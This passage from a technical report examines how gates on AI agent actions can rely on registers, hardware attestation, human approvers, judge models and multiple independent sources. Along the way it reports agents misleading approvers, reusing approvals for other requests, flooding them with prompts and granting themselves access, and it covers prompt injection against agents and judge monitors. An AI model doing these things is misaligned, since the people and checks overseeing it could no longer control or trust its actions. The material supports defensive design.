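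The Office considered making access to a health record compulsory, with a free video visit as the alternative. It decided against this partly because an estimated 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic offer patients both options and record the reason if they decline. It proposed stricter conditions for some riskier drugs. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for example, would need current laboratory values on file before a renewal. This would add an attester, the laboratory, that is much better placed than the patient to know the relevant fact. The Office also wanted the heart drug flecainide removed from the list, and the state has since dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

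TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations and judged 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate. So in about 6 of every 100 cases the system recommended renewal and the physician disagreed, and in about 9 it escalated the case but the physician did not endorse the escalation. Doctronic rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at worst in the disagreements it had analysed by about three months in, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

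These figures are weak evidence that the preconditions held. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review. Agreement between the system and a physician also measures judgement more than fact. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug, both could read the same interview, reach the same conclusion and be wrong. The programme was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare reported these results.

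The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which licenses the state's physicians, had no part in approving the programme. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

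In October, Utah announced three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI will handle renewals with checks much like Doctronic's, and Expect Fitness will draft physical therapy plans. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists a pilot by a company called Legion and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

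The third new pilot, by Nolla Health, lets an AI system prescribe eight acne creams and gels without an earlier prescription. The system works from a scan of the patient's face and the patient's own medical history, so it lacks the earlier prescription, the one clinical fact that Doctronic can check against outside records. The risks are lower, since the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, so the company has less control over at least that part of the checking. But HealthDay reports that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it, and a pharmacist could easily assume that the clinician had checked something.

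### Signed attributes in the European Union

The EU's digital identity framework comes closer to providing attestations a gate could use. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, in force since May 2024, provides for "electronic attestations of attributes", signed statements about a person or organisation, for example that someone holds a medical qualification. People can keep them in a digital wallet and present them when needed, much as the agent carries evidence in Salfeld-Nebgen's model.

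The regulation gives attestations different legal weight depending on who issues them. A public body responsible for an official register may issue attestations from it, or have another body do so on its behalf. A private company may issue "qualified" attestations if its national supervisory body has granted it qualified status, which depends on an outside assessment at least every two years. Both kinds have the same legal effect as a lawful paper document. Other companies may issue ordinary attestations, under lighter supervision and without that guaranteed legal effect. A qualified company can attest that a doctor is licensed, but it doesn't decide whether the doctor keeps the licence, so its attestation could remain in force after a suspension if the company learned of the suspension late.

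Member states have until late December 2026 to offer their citizens a wallet and to let qualified issuers check important attributes, including professional licences, against public registers. A gate that relies on these attestations in December 2026 therefore has a legal framework behind it, but its operator still has to find out which issuers and registers are working in each country.

### Hardware as an attester

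A security chip can provide evidence for preconditions about software, such as whether an approved version of the agent is running. RFC 9334, an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, divides the work among several roles. The Attester is the machine under examination, and it produces signed evidence about its own state. An Endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the chip and its keys. A Reference Value Provider, such as the software's developer, supplies the measurements expected from a machine in good order. A Verifier compares the evidence with those values and issues a result, and a Relying Party, here the gate, decides what to do with it. This report has so far used "attester" for a party that checks a fact and vouches for the answer, which is closer to RFC 9334's Verifier than to its Attester.

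The measurements build up as the machine starts. The machine hashes each component before running it, and the chip combines that hash with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = H(old value ‖ component's hash)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two strings. Software can't set these registers to arbitrary values, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. The Verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the register values. A different component would change the values, and an old reply would contain the wrong number.

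Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes linking this evidence to the agent's record of its actions. The agent's software signs that record, so on its own it is a self-report. In his design, the chip also signs a hash of the recorded outcome, which ties the record to a machine in a known state. He tested four cases on a chip emulated in software. The checker accepted a correct record from a machine in good order, flagged a changed measurement that stood in for a swapped AI model, and rejected both a replayed reply and a forged outcome. The binding worked as designed in these tests, but an emulated chip can't show how well real hardware resists an attacker.

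In *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, an IETF draft from August, Sokolov (2026) sent evidence from an emulated chip to Veraison, an existing open-source Verifier. Veraison approved the good machine and returned failing results for a changed measurement and for altered evidence. The test didn't include a replayed reply, and the scheme Sokolov used in Veraison didn't compare the random numbers, so it is unclear whether this setup would detect old evidence.

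The draft's payment example shows a limit of hardware evidence. A person authorises an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. The record contains hashes of the authorisation, the payment instruction and the result, along with a reference to the evidence about the machine. If the agent attaches a different authorisation, the machine can still pass every hardware check, because the right software is running on the right computer. The gate has to check the authorisation itself to find the fault. Similarly, a chip can provide evidence of which software looked up a doctor's licence, but not of whether the licence is valid. Sokolov says that his scheme doesn't turn a self-reported action into an independently observed one.

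The evidence has gaps even on the narrower question of which software ran. To identify an AI model, the machine must measure the model's files, and not every deployment does so. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey, explains that the hardware protections usually don't cover outside tools and data services. A prompt injection can also mislead an approved agent without changing the software that the chip measured. Finally, the operator may keep the machine in its own building, where it could attempt the kind of physical attack that researchers have used to extract attestation keys from secure hardware.

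Hardware may be most useful for strengthening other attesters. The hospital's interaction service failed the control test because the administrators who ran the agent could also change the service. If a chip showed the gate that the service was running exactly the version an outside auditor had examined, the administrators could no longer alter the code unnoticed without attacking the chip. They could still give the service an out-of-date list of interactions.

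## Can a human approver or another AI model be the attester?

Some preconditions can't be checked against a register or by running a test. Whether a drug suits a particular patient, or whether a release is worth its risks, is a matter of judgement, so organisations usually ask a person to approve the action. The approval then works as an attestation, because the gate lets the action run based on that person's statement. An approver appointed by the organisation has the standing to give it. Observation and control are harder to secure, because approvers often know only what appears on a screen, and the agent may have written that text.

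### What an approval record can establish

A record marked "approved" may combine four separate claims into one. For example, a hospital might require a physician to approve each prescription an agent writes with a passkey, a signing key stored on her phone.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone touched the phone | The phone registers a touch | Who it was |
| The enrolled physician unlocked it | A PIN, fingerprint or face check | What she was looking at |
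| She saw the actual prescription | Trusted software displayed the drug, dose and patient from the order itself | Whether she read them |
| She decided for this prescription | A deliberate confirmation that is valid only for those details | Whether she understood them or felt under pressure |

Gervais's opinion article *What proof of human presence must mean* explains that WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, tests the first two claims separately. Passing the second test doesn't show whether the person used a PIN or a fingerprint, so a gate that requires a fingerprint can't rely on that result alone. An attacker may also replay a stored biometric sample, so some systems look for signs that the sample came from a living person at that moment.

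Even a live face doesn't show that its owner approved an action. A phone's front camera can capture its owner's face during ordinary use, so the US standards agency NIST requires a deliberate step in that case, such as tapping a button. The tap shows that the physician meant to log in, but not that she approved this prescription. A system may also label an action "human-approved" when the action ran under a general rule that someone approved weeks earlier. That may be legitimate, but Gervais argues that the record should distinguish it from a fresh approval.

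An approval is worthless if the agent can produce it itself. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an AI office assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself without being told to. For riskier requests, the article recommends a confirmation that an agent can't imitate, such as a passkey tap.

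### What the approval screen has to show

European payment law already ties approval of a remote electronic payment to the amount and payee. The payer must see both, and the authentication code must be specific to them. Changing either one invalidates the code.

The code stops changes after approval, but an agent can mislead the approver beforehand by describing one action and requesting another. The screen must therefore take its details from the action the system will execute. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built a gateway that does this (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026).

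1. The gateway converts the agent's request into a standard form and stores it.
2. It builds the approval card from the stored request. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
3. The user's phone signs a value that depends on the hash of the stored request.
4. The gateway executes the stored request once, and nothing else.

The hash serves the same purpose as the action digest in the Ethereum draft, except that a person signs. But the phone doesn't display what it signs, so the user still has to trust the approval page to show the matching card.

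In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker controls the agent, which blind-copies the attacker and leaves that recipient out of its description. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 AI models whether to approve the email. All 15 approved it when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card, which listed both recipients. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30 per cent from the descriptions and 98 per cent from the cards.

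The fuller display also led the models to refuse more harmless requests. They refused 16 per cent of those shown on cards and none of those the agent described. Most of the refusals cited placeholder text that the researchers had left in the messages. Excluding those refusals, the rate would have been 2 per cent. The researchers did not test people, so the experiment shows how much the source of the text matters but not how often a human would notice the extra recipient.

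### When an approval counts as a person's own

An agent can present a genuine approval for one request as permission for another. Agents often choose the labels for their own requests, so an agent could label a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and then use that approval to justify a refund. An early draft of the protocol described in *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) would have accepted the approval.

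In the October 2026 version, agents attach log records to the messages they send each other. A separate service, the signer, holds the log and the signing keys where the agents can't access them. A message must meet three conditions to prove that Alice approved a refund.

- *Linked records.* The message includes Alice's answer, the request she answered, and the tool call that the request was about. The records must refer to one another.
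- *A named person.* The signer's settings list Alice as an approver. An answer from another agent doesn't count, and neither does self-approval.
- *Coverage.* The approval covers the refund in the message. Either the tool and its arguments match exactly, or Alice approved a limited permission that this refund relies on.

The coverage check stops an agent from using approval of a $5 refund to obtain $50, but not from using it twice to obtain two identical $5 refunds. A single-use approval therefore needs a value unique to each request, similar to the intent identifier.

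Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained a lie. It accepted 10 of the lies, all based on outdated evidence, such as a test that passed before someone changed the code. The protocol assumes that the signer is honest and that nobody can impersonate Alice to the signer. If both assumptions hold, the records establish that Alice approved this refund, but not that she read the request. Agents may also put pressure on a genuine approver. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in a UK AI Security Institute test, an agent created fake identities to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to approve malicious code.

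### How carefully people review requests

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The same users also reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't simply accept whatever it proposes.

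Anthropic ran a more informative experiment, in which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain the difference, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50.

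The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Independent studies are smaller but also find that people approve many requests they should probably refuse.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study, with a preregistered analysis plan, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. They spent 142 seconds on average on the day's prompts, or about 8 seconds per prompt.

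Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Of the 34, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome without having asked for it. But 12 also let it read private messages. An approver is entitled to extend the task, but the record doesn't show whether she meant to or approved the request without thinking about it.

Better information seems to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user says that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the last request seems harmless on its own. Each volunteer used one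 of four displays.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

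Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the overall effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two displays was small enough to be chance, and Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with that display, the same number as with the full log. Human review therefore only partly protects against harmful plans made of permitted steps.

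Approvers may think they are more careful than they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 47.7 per cent believed they read permission requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had approved actions automatically in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some overlap. For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code.

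A compromised agent can also wear down its approver by sending more requests. Kodathala and colleagues measured protection against this in seven software systems that run agents, and none limited a flood of requests within a single run. The gate should therefore cap requests itself, and the organisation should reserve human approval for the few actions that a person has the time and knowledge to judge.

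### What a model can add

An AI model can review requests a person has no time to read. It can also answer questions that a register or fixed test can't settle, such as whether an action falls within what the user asked for. If a user says "clean up old branches", a rule can check whether the agent is allowed to delete branches, but it can't easily determine whether the user meant to include shared ones.

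The model's signed statement should be limited to the fact that a given version of the model, with given instructions and inputs, judged the action to be within the request. That makes it more like a test result than a licensing board's decision. A separate service should choose the inputs and sign the result, so that the agent can't keep rephrasing its request until the model approves it.

A model that judges an agent's actions often has to read text that an attacker may have written, so a prompt injection that misleads the agent may mislead the judge too. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) measured how much security an organisation loses by relying on such a judge. Its system, from October 2026, sits outside the agent and intercepts its file changes and network requests. A written policy lists the trusted sources and the places where sensitive data may go. The policy allows an action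 if, for example, the recipient's address comes from the user's own request, and it can forbid some actions. If the policy can't settle whether to allow an action, the system holds it until a model releases or refuses it.

Meanwhile the agent continues on a temporary copy, so the judge can see what happens next. Suppose the agent follows a web guide and installs a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many projects use such scripts legitimately, but this one tries to send a private key to an attacker when it runs. The policy blocks the transfer, and the judge then has good evidence for discarding the script.

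On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material the agent reads, attacks succeeded in 47.0 per cent of cases without a defence and 2.7 per cent with Kairos, and the agent completed 85.1 per cent of ordinary tasks with Kairos. When Hempel and colleagues replaced the judge with automatic refusal, attack success stayed within the variation they would expect between runs, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of ordinary tasks, about half as many.

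The judge probably did little harm because it could decide so little. The policy itself allowed 83 per cent of the actions in ordinary tasks, and the judge can't release anything that the policy forbids. A gate that let a model overrule a licensing board would be much riskier. Hempel and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so they could have missed a small harm.

The AgentDojo attacks didn't adapt to the defence either. In a separate test where an attacker rewrote its instructions over six rounds, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence. The successful attacks used tasks in which the user had told the agent to act on a document, because the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's. A physician who tells an agent to "follow the specialist's letter" exposes it to the same attack from anyone who can alter the letter. The attacker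 in the test learned only whether each attempt worked, so one who knew how the judge operated might succeed more often.

Another approach is to keep text that could mislead the judge away from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model check that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it read. The agent can't use its explanations to persuade the judge, and text planted in those files or pages can't reach the judge directly. But the judge also can't tell whether the agent got a job number from a real database or made it up.

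The check blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

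### Do the judge and the agent make the same mistakes?

A second model adds little if it fails wherever the first one does, which can happen when both receive the same misleading information. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiment, individual models working from the agent's description caught between 13 and 52 per cent of attacks. But for three kinds of attack, including hidden extra recipients, none of the 15 models caught a single case. The description contained no sign of these attacks, so more models, or models from other companies, wouldn't have helped. The card solved the problem by giving the models the missing facts.

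Models may also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data or come from the same developer. Anthropic's check may have this weakness because one Claude model reviews the actions of another. Hempel and colleagues varied the agent and the judge among three Qwen3.5 models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and scored each pair on security and completed work combined. The middle-sized model judging itself tied for the best score, 93.1 out of 100, and the smallest judging itself had the worst, 68.8. But the smallest model was the weakest agent under every judge, so self-judging may not have caused its low score. Even the mixed pairs may share blind spots because all three models belong to one family.

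### The case for using models anyway

An organisation considering a model as the attester needs to compare it with the human reviewers it would otherwise have. Anthropic ran its model check on the same dangerous commands that its 1,053 testers saw. The check blocked 89 per cent of them, while the testers refused 13.6 per cent, and its performance didn't fall as sessions grew longer. A model can also review every request at any hour, and an organisation can test it in bulk before relying on it. Kodathala and colleagues, for example, collected 6,120 decisions from their 15 models for less than nine dollars.

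These are strong reasons to prefer a model to someone clicking through dozens of prompts, but weaker reasons to replace a physician reviewing a single prescription with the patient's record open, because neither study tested that kind of review. Anthropic says its check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Some rules also require a particular person to decide, as the DEA's do for controlled drugs, and accuracy doesn't qualify a model to take that person's place.

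One compromise is to have a model review every action and pass doubtful cases to a person, but the person may approve actions that the model was right to flag. Yan tested this arrangement with another 44 participants. A model handled eight of the 18 actions itself and passed on ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46.1 per cent of the time. The prompts described each action neutrally, and a warning that explained the model's concern might have worked better.

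Requiring both reviewers to agree would avoid that problem, but in Anthropic's experiment it would have blocked few additional dangerous commands. The model missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers refused about 5 per cent of the commands that the model missed, compared with nearly 15 per cent of those it blocked, so even a person and a model tended to miss the same ones.

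## When do several attesters count as independent?

The release in Salfeld-Nebgen's example needs signatures from three services, but this doesn't protect against a failure in any one of them, because each attests to a different fact. If an attacker takes over the security scanner, the gate receives a clean scan for software full of vulnerabilities. The test and code-review services can't contradict the scan, since neither checks for vulnerabilities and their own statements are true.

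Separate conditions make some attacks harder. An attacker must corrupt three services to release software that fails the tests, has no approvals and contains serious vulnerabilities, but only the scanner if the software fails only the scan. Each added condition also adds a service that can go down. If each of three services fails to respond 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 3 per cent of releases stall.

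An organisation can protect itself against a bad attester in two ways. It can ask several attesters about the *same* fact and require some number of them to agree, or it can rely on an anchor, a source it assumes to be sound and guards accordingly. Asking several attesters helps only if they don't all fail together.

### Two signatures out of three

Suppose the organisation uses three scanners, and the gate accepts the scan if at least two of them sign that the software has no serious vulnerabilities. Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, gives a bound for rules of this kind, as part of a paper on when groups of AI agents may change their conclusions. Let *n* be the number of attesters, *k* the number of signatures required, and *p* the chance that an attacker compromises any one attester. The chance that the attacker can collect enough false signatures is at most

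Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j attesters out of n, so each term is the chance that the attacker compromises exactly j of them. For two signatures out of three and a 1 per cent chance each, the sum is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

That is about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single scanner. The same calculation also applies to honest mistakes if *p* is the chance that an attester signs this false statement for any reason.

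The bound assumes that attesters fail independently, that nobody can forge a sound attester's signature, and that a sound attester never signs the false statement. Alqithami notes that the bound doesn't cover shared sources or deceived honest attesters. For example, three drug-interaction services that receive the same incomplete list of a patient's medicines could each do their job correctly and still sign that a dangerous new drug is safe.

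Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, use one to calibrate 31 models of systems whose parts can fail at the same moment. In the simplest version, a shared cause takes out every component at once. Suppose that a tenth of each scanner's 1 per cent failure chance is shared. The shared event then has a chance of 0.001, and each scanner has a further chance of about 0.009 of failing alone. The gate accepts a false scan if the shared event happens, or if it doesn't happen and at least two scanners fail alone:

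0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012.

The risk is about four times as high as with independent failures, and the shared event accounts for roughly four-fifths of it. Both inputs, the 1 per cent and the tenth, are invented. The model is also crude, since a real shared cause might affect only two of the three scanners. But it shows why adding attesters soon stops helping.

| Rule | Chance of a false approval, independent failures | Chance of a false approval, a tenth of failures shared |
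|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

Requiring three of five signatures instead of two of three cuts the risk thirtyfold if failures are independent, but by only about a fifth if a tenth of failures are shared. Adding more signatures cannot bring the risk below 0.001, the chance of the shared event. If three scanners use the same vulnerability database, the organisation would do better to replace one with a scanner that uses a different database than to buy two more that use the same one.

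Extra validators add nothing if they all miss the same faults. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) simulated three validators that each miss a fault 20 per cent of the time. All three missed it in 0.8 per cent of cases when their errors were independent, and in 20 per cent when their errors were perfectly correlated. The simulation confirms the formula but doesn't measure real validators. According to the paper, validators with different methods should have less correlated errors, but not wholly independent ones.

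Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence either. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites research on N-version programming, in which engineers write several versions of the same software in the hope that they won't share faults. Experiments showed that writing the versions separately was not enough to justify assuming they were independent, and the paper applies the same warning to AI models.

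### Counting what an attacker has to corrupt

Few organisations could estimate a beta factor for a licensing board and a hospital. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) avoid needing one by counting how many *control domains* an attacker would have to corrupt. A control domain is a set of systems that one compromise or one decision-maker can alter together.

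Each attestation has a *dependency set*, made up of every control domain that could remove or alter the attestation on its own. The *corruption-distinct count*, m, is the size of the smallest group of domains that includes at least one member of every dependency set (a minimum hitting set). Pandey and colleagues illustrate dependency sets with sanctions lists. The following invented case extends their illustration to four attestations that a company is under sanctions.

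| Attestation | Dependency set |
|---|---|
| The United Nations lists the company | UN |
| Country A lists it, copying the UN | A, UN |
| Country B lists it, copying the UN | B, UN |
| Country C lists it after its own investigation | C |

The UN belongs to all of the first three sets, so an attacker who corrupts the UN's list can erase all three entries, and m is 1. Adding country C's listing raises m to 2. A bank that searches every list will still find the company after any m − 1 corruptions, because at least one uncorrupted entry remains.

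Shared dependencies are harder to spot when no single domain supports every attester. Suppose three drug interaction services, X, Y and Z, draw on three drug databases, and a false entry in either of a service's databases makes its answer wrong. X uses databases 1 and 2, Y uses 2 and 3, and Z uses 1 and 3. No database feeds all three services, so an attacker must corrupt at least two to falsify every answer, and m is 2. But if the gate accepts any two matching answers, an attacker can get a false answer accepted by corrupting only database 2, because it feeds both X and Y.

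The count m therefore doesn't show how safe a majority rule is. To measure that, Pandey and colleagues use the largest number of attestations that *k* corrupted domains can alter, which is 2 in the database example when one domain is corrupted. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) proposes a more direct measure, the smallest number of underlying sources of failure that reach enough approvers to authorise the action. In this example it is 1.

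Pandey and colleagues give each control domain one vote per fact, however many records it issues, so that copies don't add votes. Tracing copies back to their originals would not be enough, because a corrupted source can also write new originals. Suppose an honest source gives account 111 for a payment, and a corrupted one issues two separate records giving account 222. A gate that counts original records and tolerates one dissenter has two votes to one for account 222 and pays the attacker, while a gate that counts domains has one vote on each side and abstains. Pandey and colleagues got both results when they ran this case. Each record also needs a signature that ties it to its domain, since otherwise the attacker could gain votes by inventing domains.

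The accuracy of the count depends on the accuracy of the list of dependencies behind it. Pandey and colleagues group all attestations of unknown origin into a single "unknown" domain. The gate then abstains more often, but missing information can't make it approve something false. They also warn that a common shortcut for computing minimum hitting sets can overstate m and so make the evidence look safer than it is.

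Some argue that an audited review of attesters' dependencies every quarter is enough because institutions change slowly. That may be true of sanctions authorities, but a software service can change its hosting company or data supplier overnight, so its operator should probably have to report such changes at once.

### Where does an npm package come from?

Pandey and colleagues applied their count to npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Three kinds of evidence seem to confirm that a given package comes from a given code repository.

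| Apparent witness | What it says | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | The package's listing names the repository | npm |
| Build provenance | A signed record from the service that built the package names the repository | GitHub, whose Actions service ran the build |
| Back-reference | The repository declares that it produces the package | GitHub, which hosts the repository |

Of 450 npm packages examined, 16 per cent had all three witnesses, namely a registry entry, provenance and a back-reference. But GitHub Actions produced the provenance in every case, and the back-reference is a file on GitHub, so an attacker who takes over the repository can forge both. These two therefore count as one independent witness, and the registry entry, which depends on npm, counts as the second. About 90 per cent of the well-attested packages relied on exactly two domains, and none relied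 on three. None of 300 packages from PyPI, the main Python registry, had three independent witnesses either, although 32 per cent seemed to.

Even a count of two independent attesters may be too high. GitHub has owned npm since 2020, so one company can alter both. The boundary between them can also disappear during an attack, as happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build provenance, describes the steps of the attack.

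1. The attacker submitted a proposed code change from outside the project, and a misconfigured automated process ran it with the trusted repository's privileges.
2. The attacker's code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of saved files that the project's release process would later reuse.
3. When the release process ran, the planted code read a credential from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

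The attacker published 84 malicious package files, all with valid provenance naming the correct repository and release process. One hijacked process therefore controlled both the signed provenance and what appeared on npm. For packages published this way, the registry entry, like the provenance, seems to depend on the project's release process, so the two would count as one independent attester.

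More witnesses to the packages' origin would not have stopped this attack, because the packages did come from TanStack's release process. SLSA says that a build service with proper isolation would have blocked it, because one build could not have planted files for another or reached the signing credential. SLSA also recommends rebuilders, independent parties who rebuild the package from the same source on their own machines. Rebuilders wouldn't have used the poisoned cache, so their version would have differed from the published one. This comparison only works if builds give identical results every time, which many projects' builds don't yet do.

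A rebuilder can't detect malicious changes that are already in the source. Microsoft's *unpacking asyncapi npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026) describes a July attack that exploited a similar misconfiguration to attack AsyncAPI, another open-source project. The attackers stole an automated account's access token and pushed unauthorised changes to the source code. The project's normal release process then built those changes and signed valid provenance for them. A rebuilder working from the same source would have reproduced the malicious package exactly. Detecting this attack requires evidence about a different fact, such as whether the project's reviewers had approved the change.

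### How many sources does a gate need?

The answer depends on whether the gate only has to avoid a wrong decision or must also reach the right one. Suppose *N* sources with no shared control domains report the same value, such as the name of the company to pay, and an attacker may corrupt up to *k* of them.

If the gate requires all N sources to agree, an attacker who corrupts up to N − 1 of them cannot make it accept a false value, because any honest source will disagree. But the attacker can block any payment by corrupting a single source, since one disagreement makes the gate abstain.

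To get the right value despite the attacker, the gate has to tolerate some disagreement. Pandey and colleagues let it accept a value if at most k sources disagree with it and no other value meets that test. The true value always meets the test, because only the corrupted sources, of which there are at most k, can disagree with it. At least N − k honest sources disagree with any false value, so no false value can meet the test if N is greater than 2k. With four sources and two corruptions, the gate might receive two votes for each of two values and be unable to tell which pair of sources is honest.

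| Independent sources (N) | Corruptions that can't cause a wrong decision if all sources must agree | Corruptions that can't prevent the right decision if the gate tolerates dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |

Tolerating dissent reduces the number of sources an attacker must corrupt. With three sources and a tolerance of one, the gate accepts any value that two sources agree on, so an attacker who corrupts two can get a false value through. The stricter rule would make the gate abstain in that case. For an opioid prescription, an organisation may well prefer to abstain and refer the case to a person. A gate that has to keep working during an attack needs the tolerant rule and enough sources to support it.

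Neither rule helps when a fact has only one source. If an attacker may have corrupted that source, the gate would receive the same evidence whether the source's statement was true or false, much as in Zhao's proof about the email log. Pandey and colleagues prove that no gate can safely act on such a fact without an anchor. They use two anchors for the bank account in a payment. The bank must confirm that the account belongs to the named company, and the account must appear on a list that the buyer approved when it first took on the supplier. Their proof assumes that no attacker controls these anchors.

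Many preconditions depend on a single source for reasons that no engineer can change. A licensing board's decision makes a licence valid, so every other source on the licence's status ultimately copies the board. The organisation can compare several copies to catch a hacked website or a stale database, but if someone corrupts the board's own register, all accurate copies will repeat the error. The organisation therefore has to treat the board as an anchor. Measured facts allow more independence, because two laboratories can each test the same blood sample, and two build services can each compile the same code.

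The theorem behind these rules covers a whole action, so it can resolve cases that can't be resolved one field at a time. Suppose an attacker can corrupt at most one source. Sources A and B report different payees, and no other source reports one, so the payee is uncertain. A reports the amount as 100 dollars, while B and C both report 900. If A were right about the amount, B and C would both be corrupt, which exceeds the limit. So A must be the corrupt source, and the gate can trust B on the payee as well. The system that Pandey and colleagues built decides each field separately, so it would abstain here, which is safe but refuses a payment that the evidence supports.

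Voting is also the wrong check for some fields. A purchase order records what the buyer agreed to spend, while an invoice records what the supplier is charging, so the two attest to different amounts. The system therefore checks that the invoiced amount doesn't exceed the order's limit plus a tolerance. This caps the loss from a false invoice but doesn't show that the invoiced amount is correct.

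### How often do independent sources exist?

These rules are useful only for facts that several independent sources can confirm. To find out how common such facts are, Pandey and colleagues examined OpenSanctions, a public collection that merges sanctions lists from many authorities. It contains 70,966 people, companies and other entities with at least one listing. They first counted each list as a separate source, then counted all lists from the same jurisdiction or body as one source.

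| Sources per entity | Each list counted separately | Related lists combined |
|---|---|---|
| One only | 62.5% | 74.6% |
| Two or more | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Three or more | 22.7% | 14.9% |

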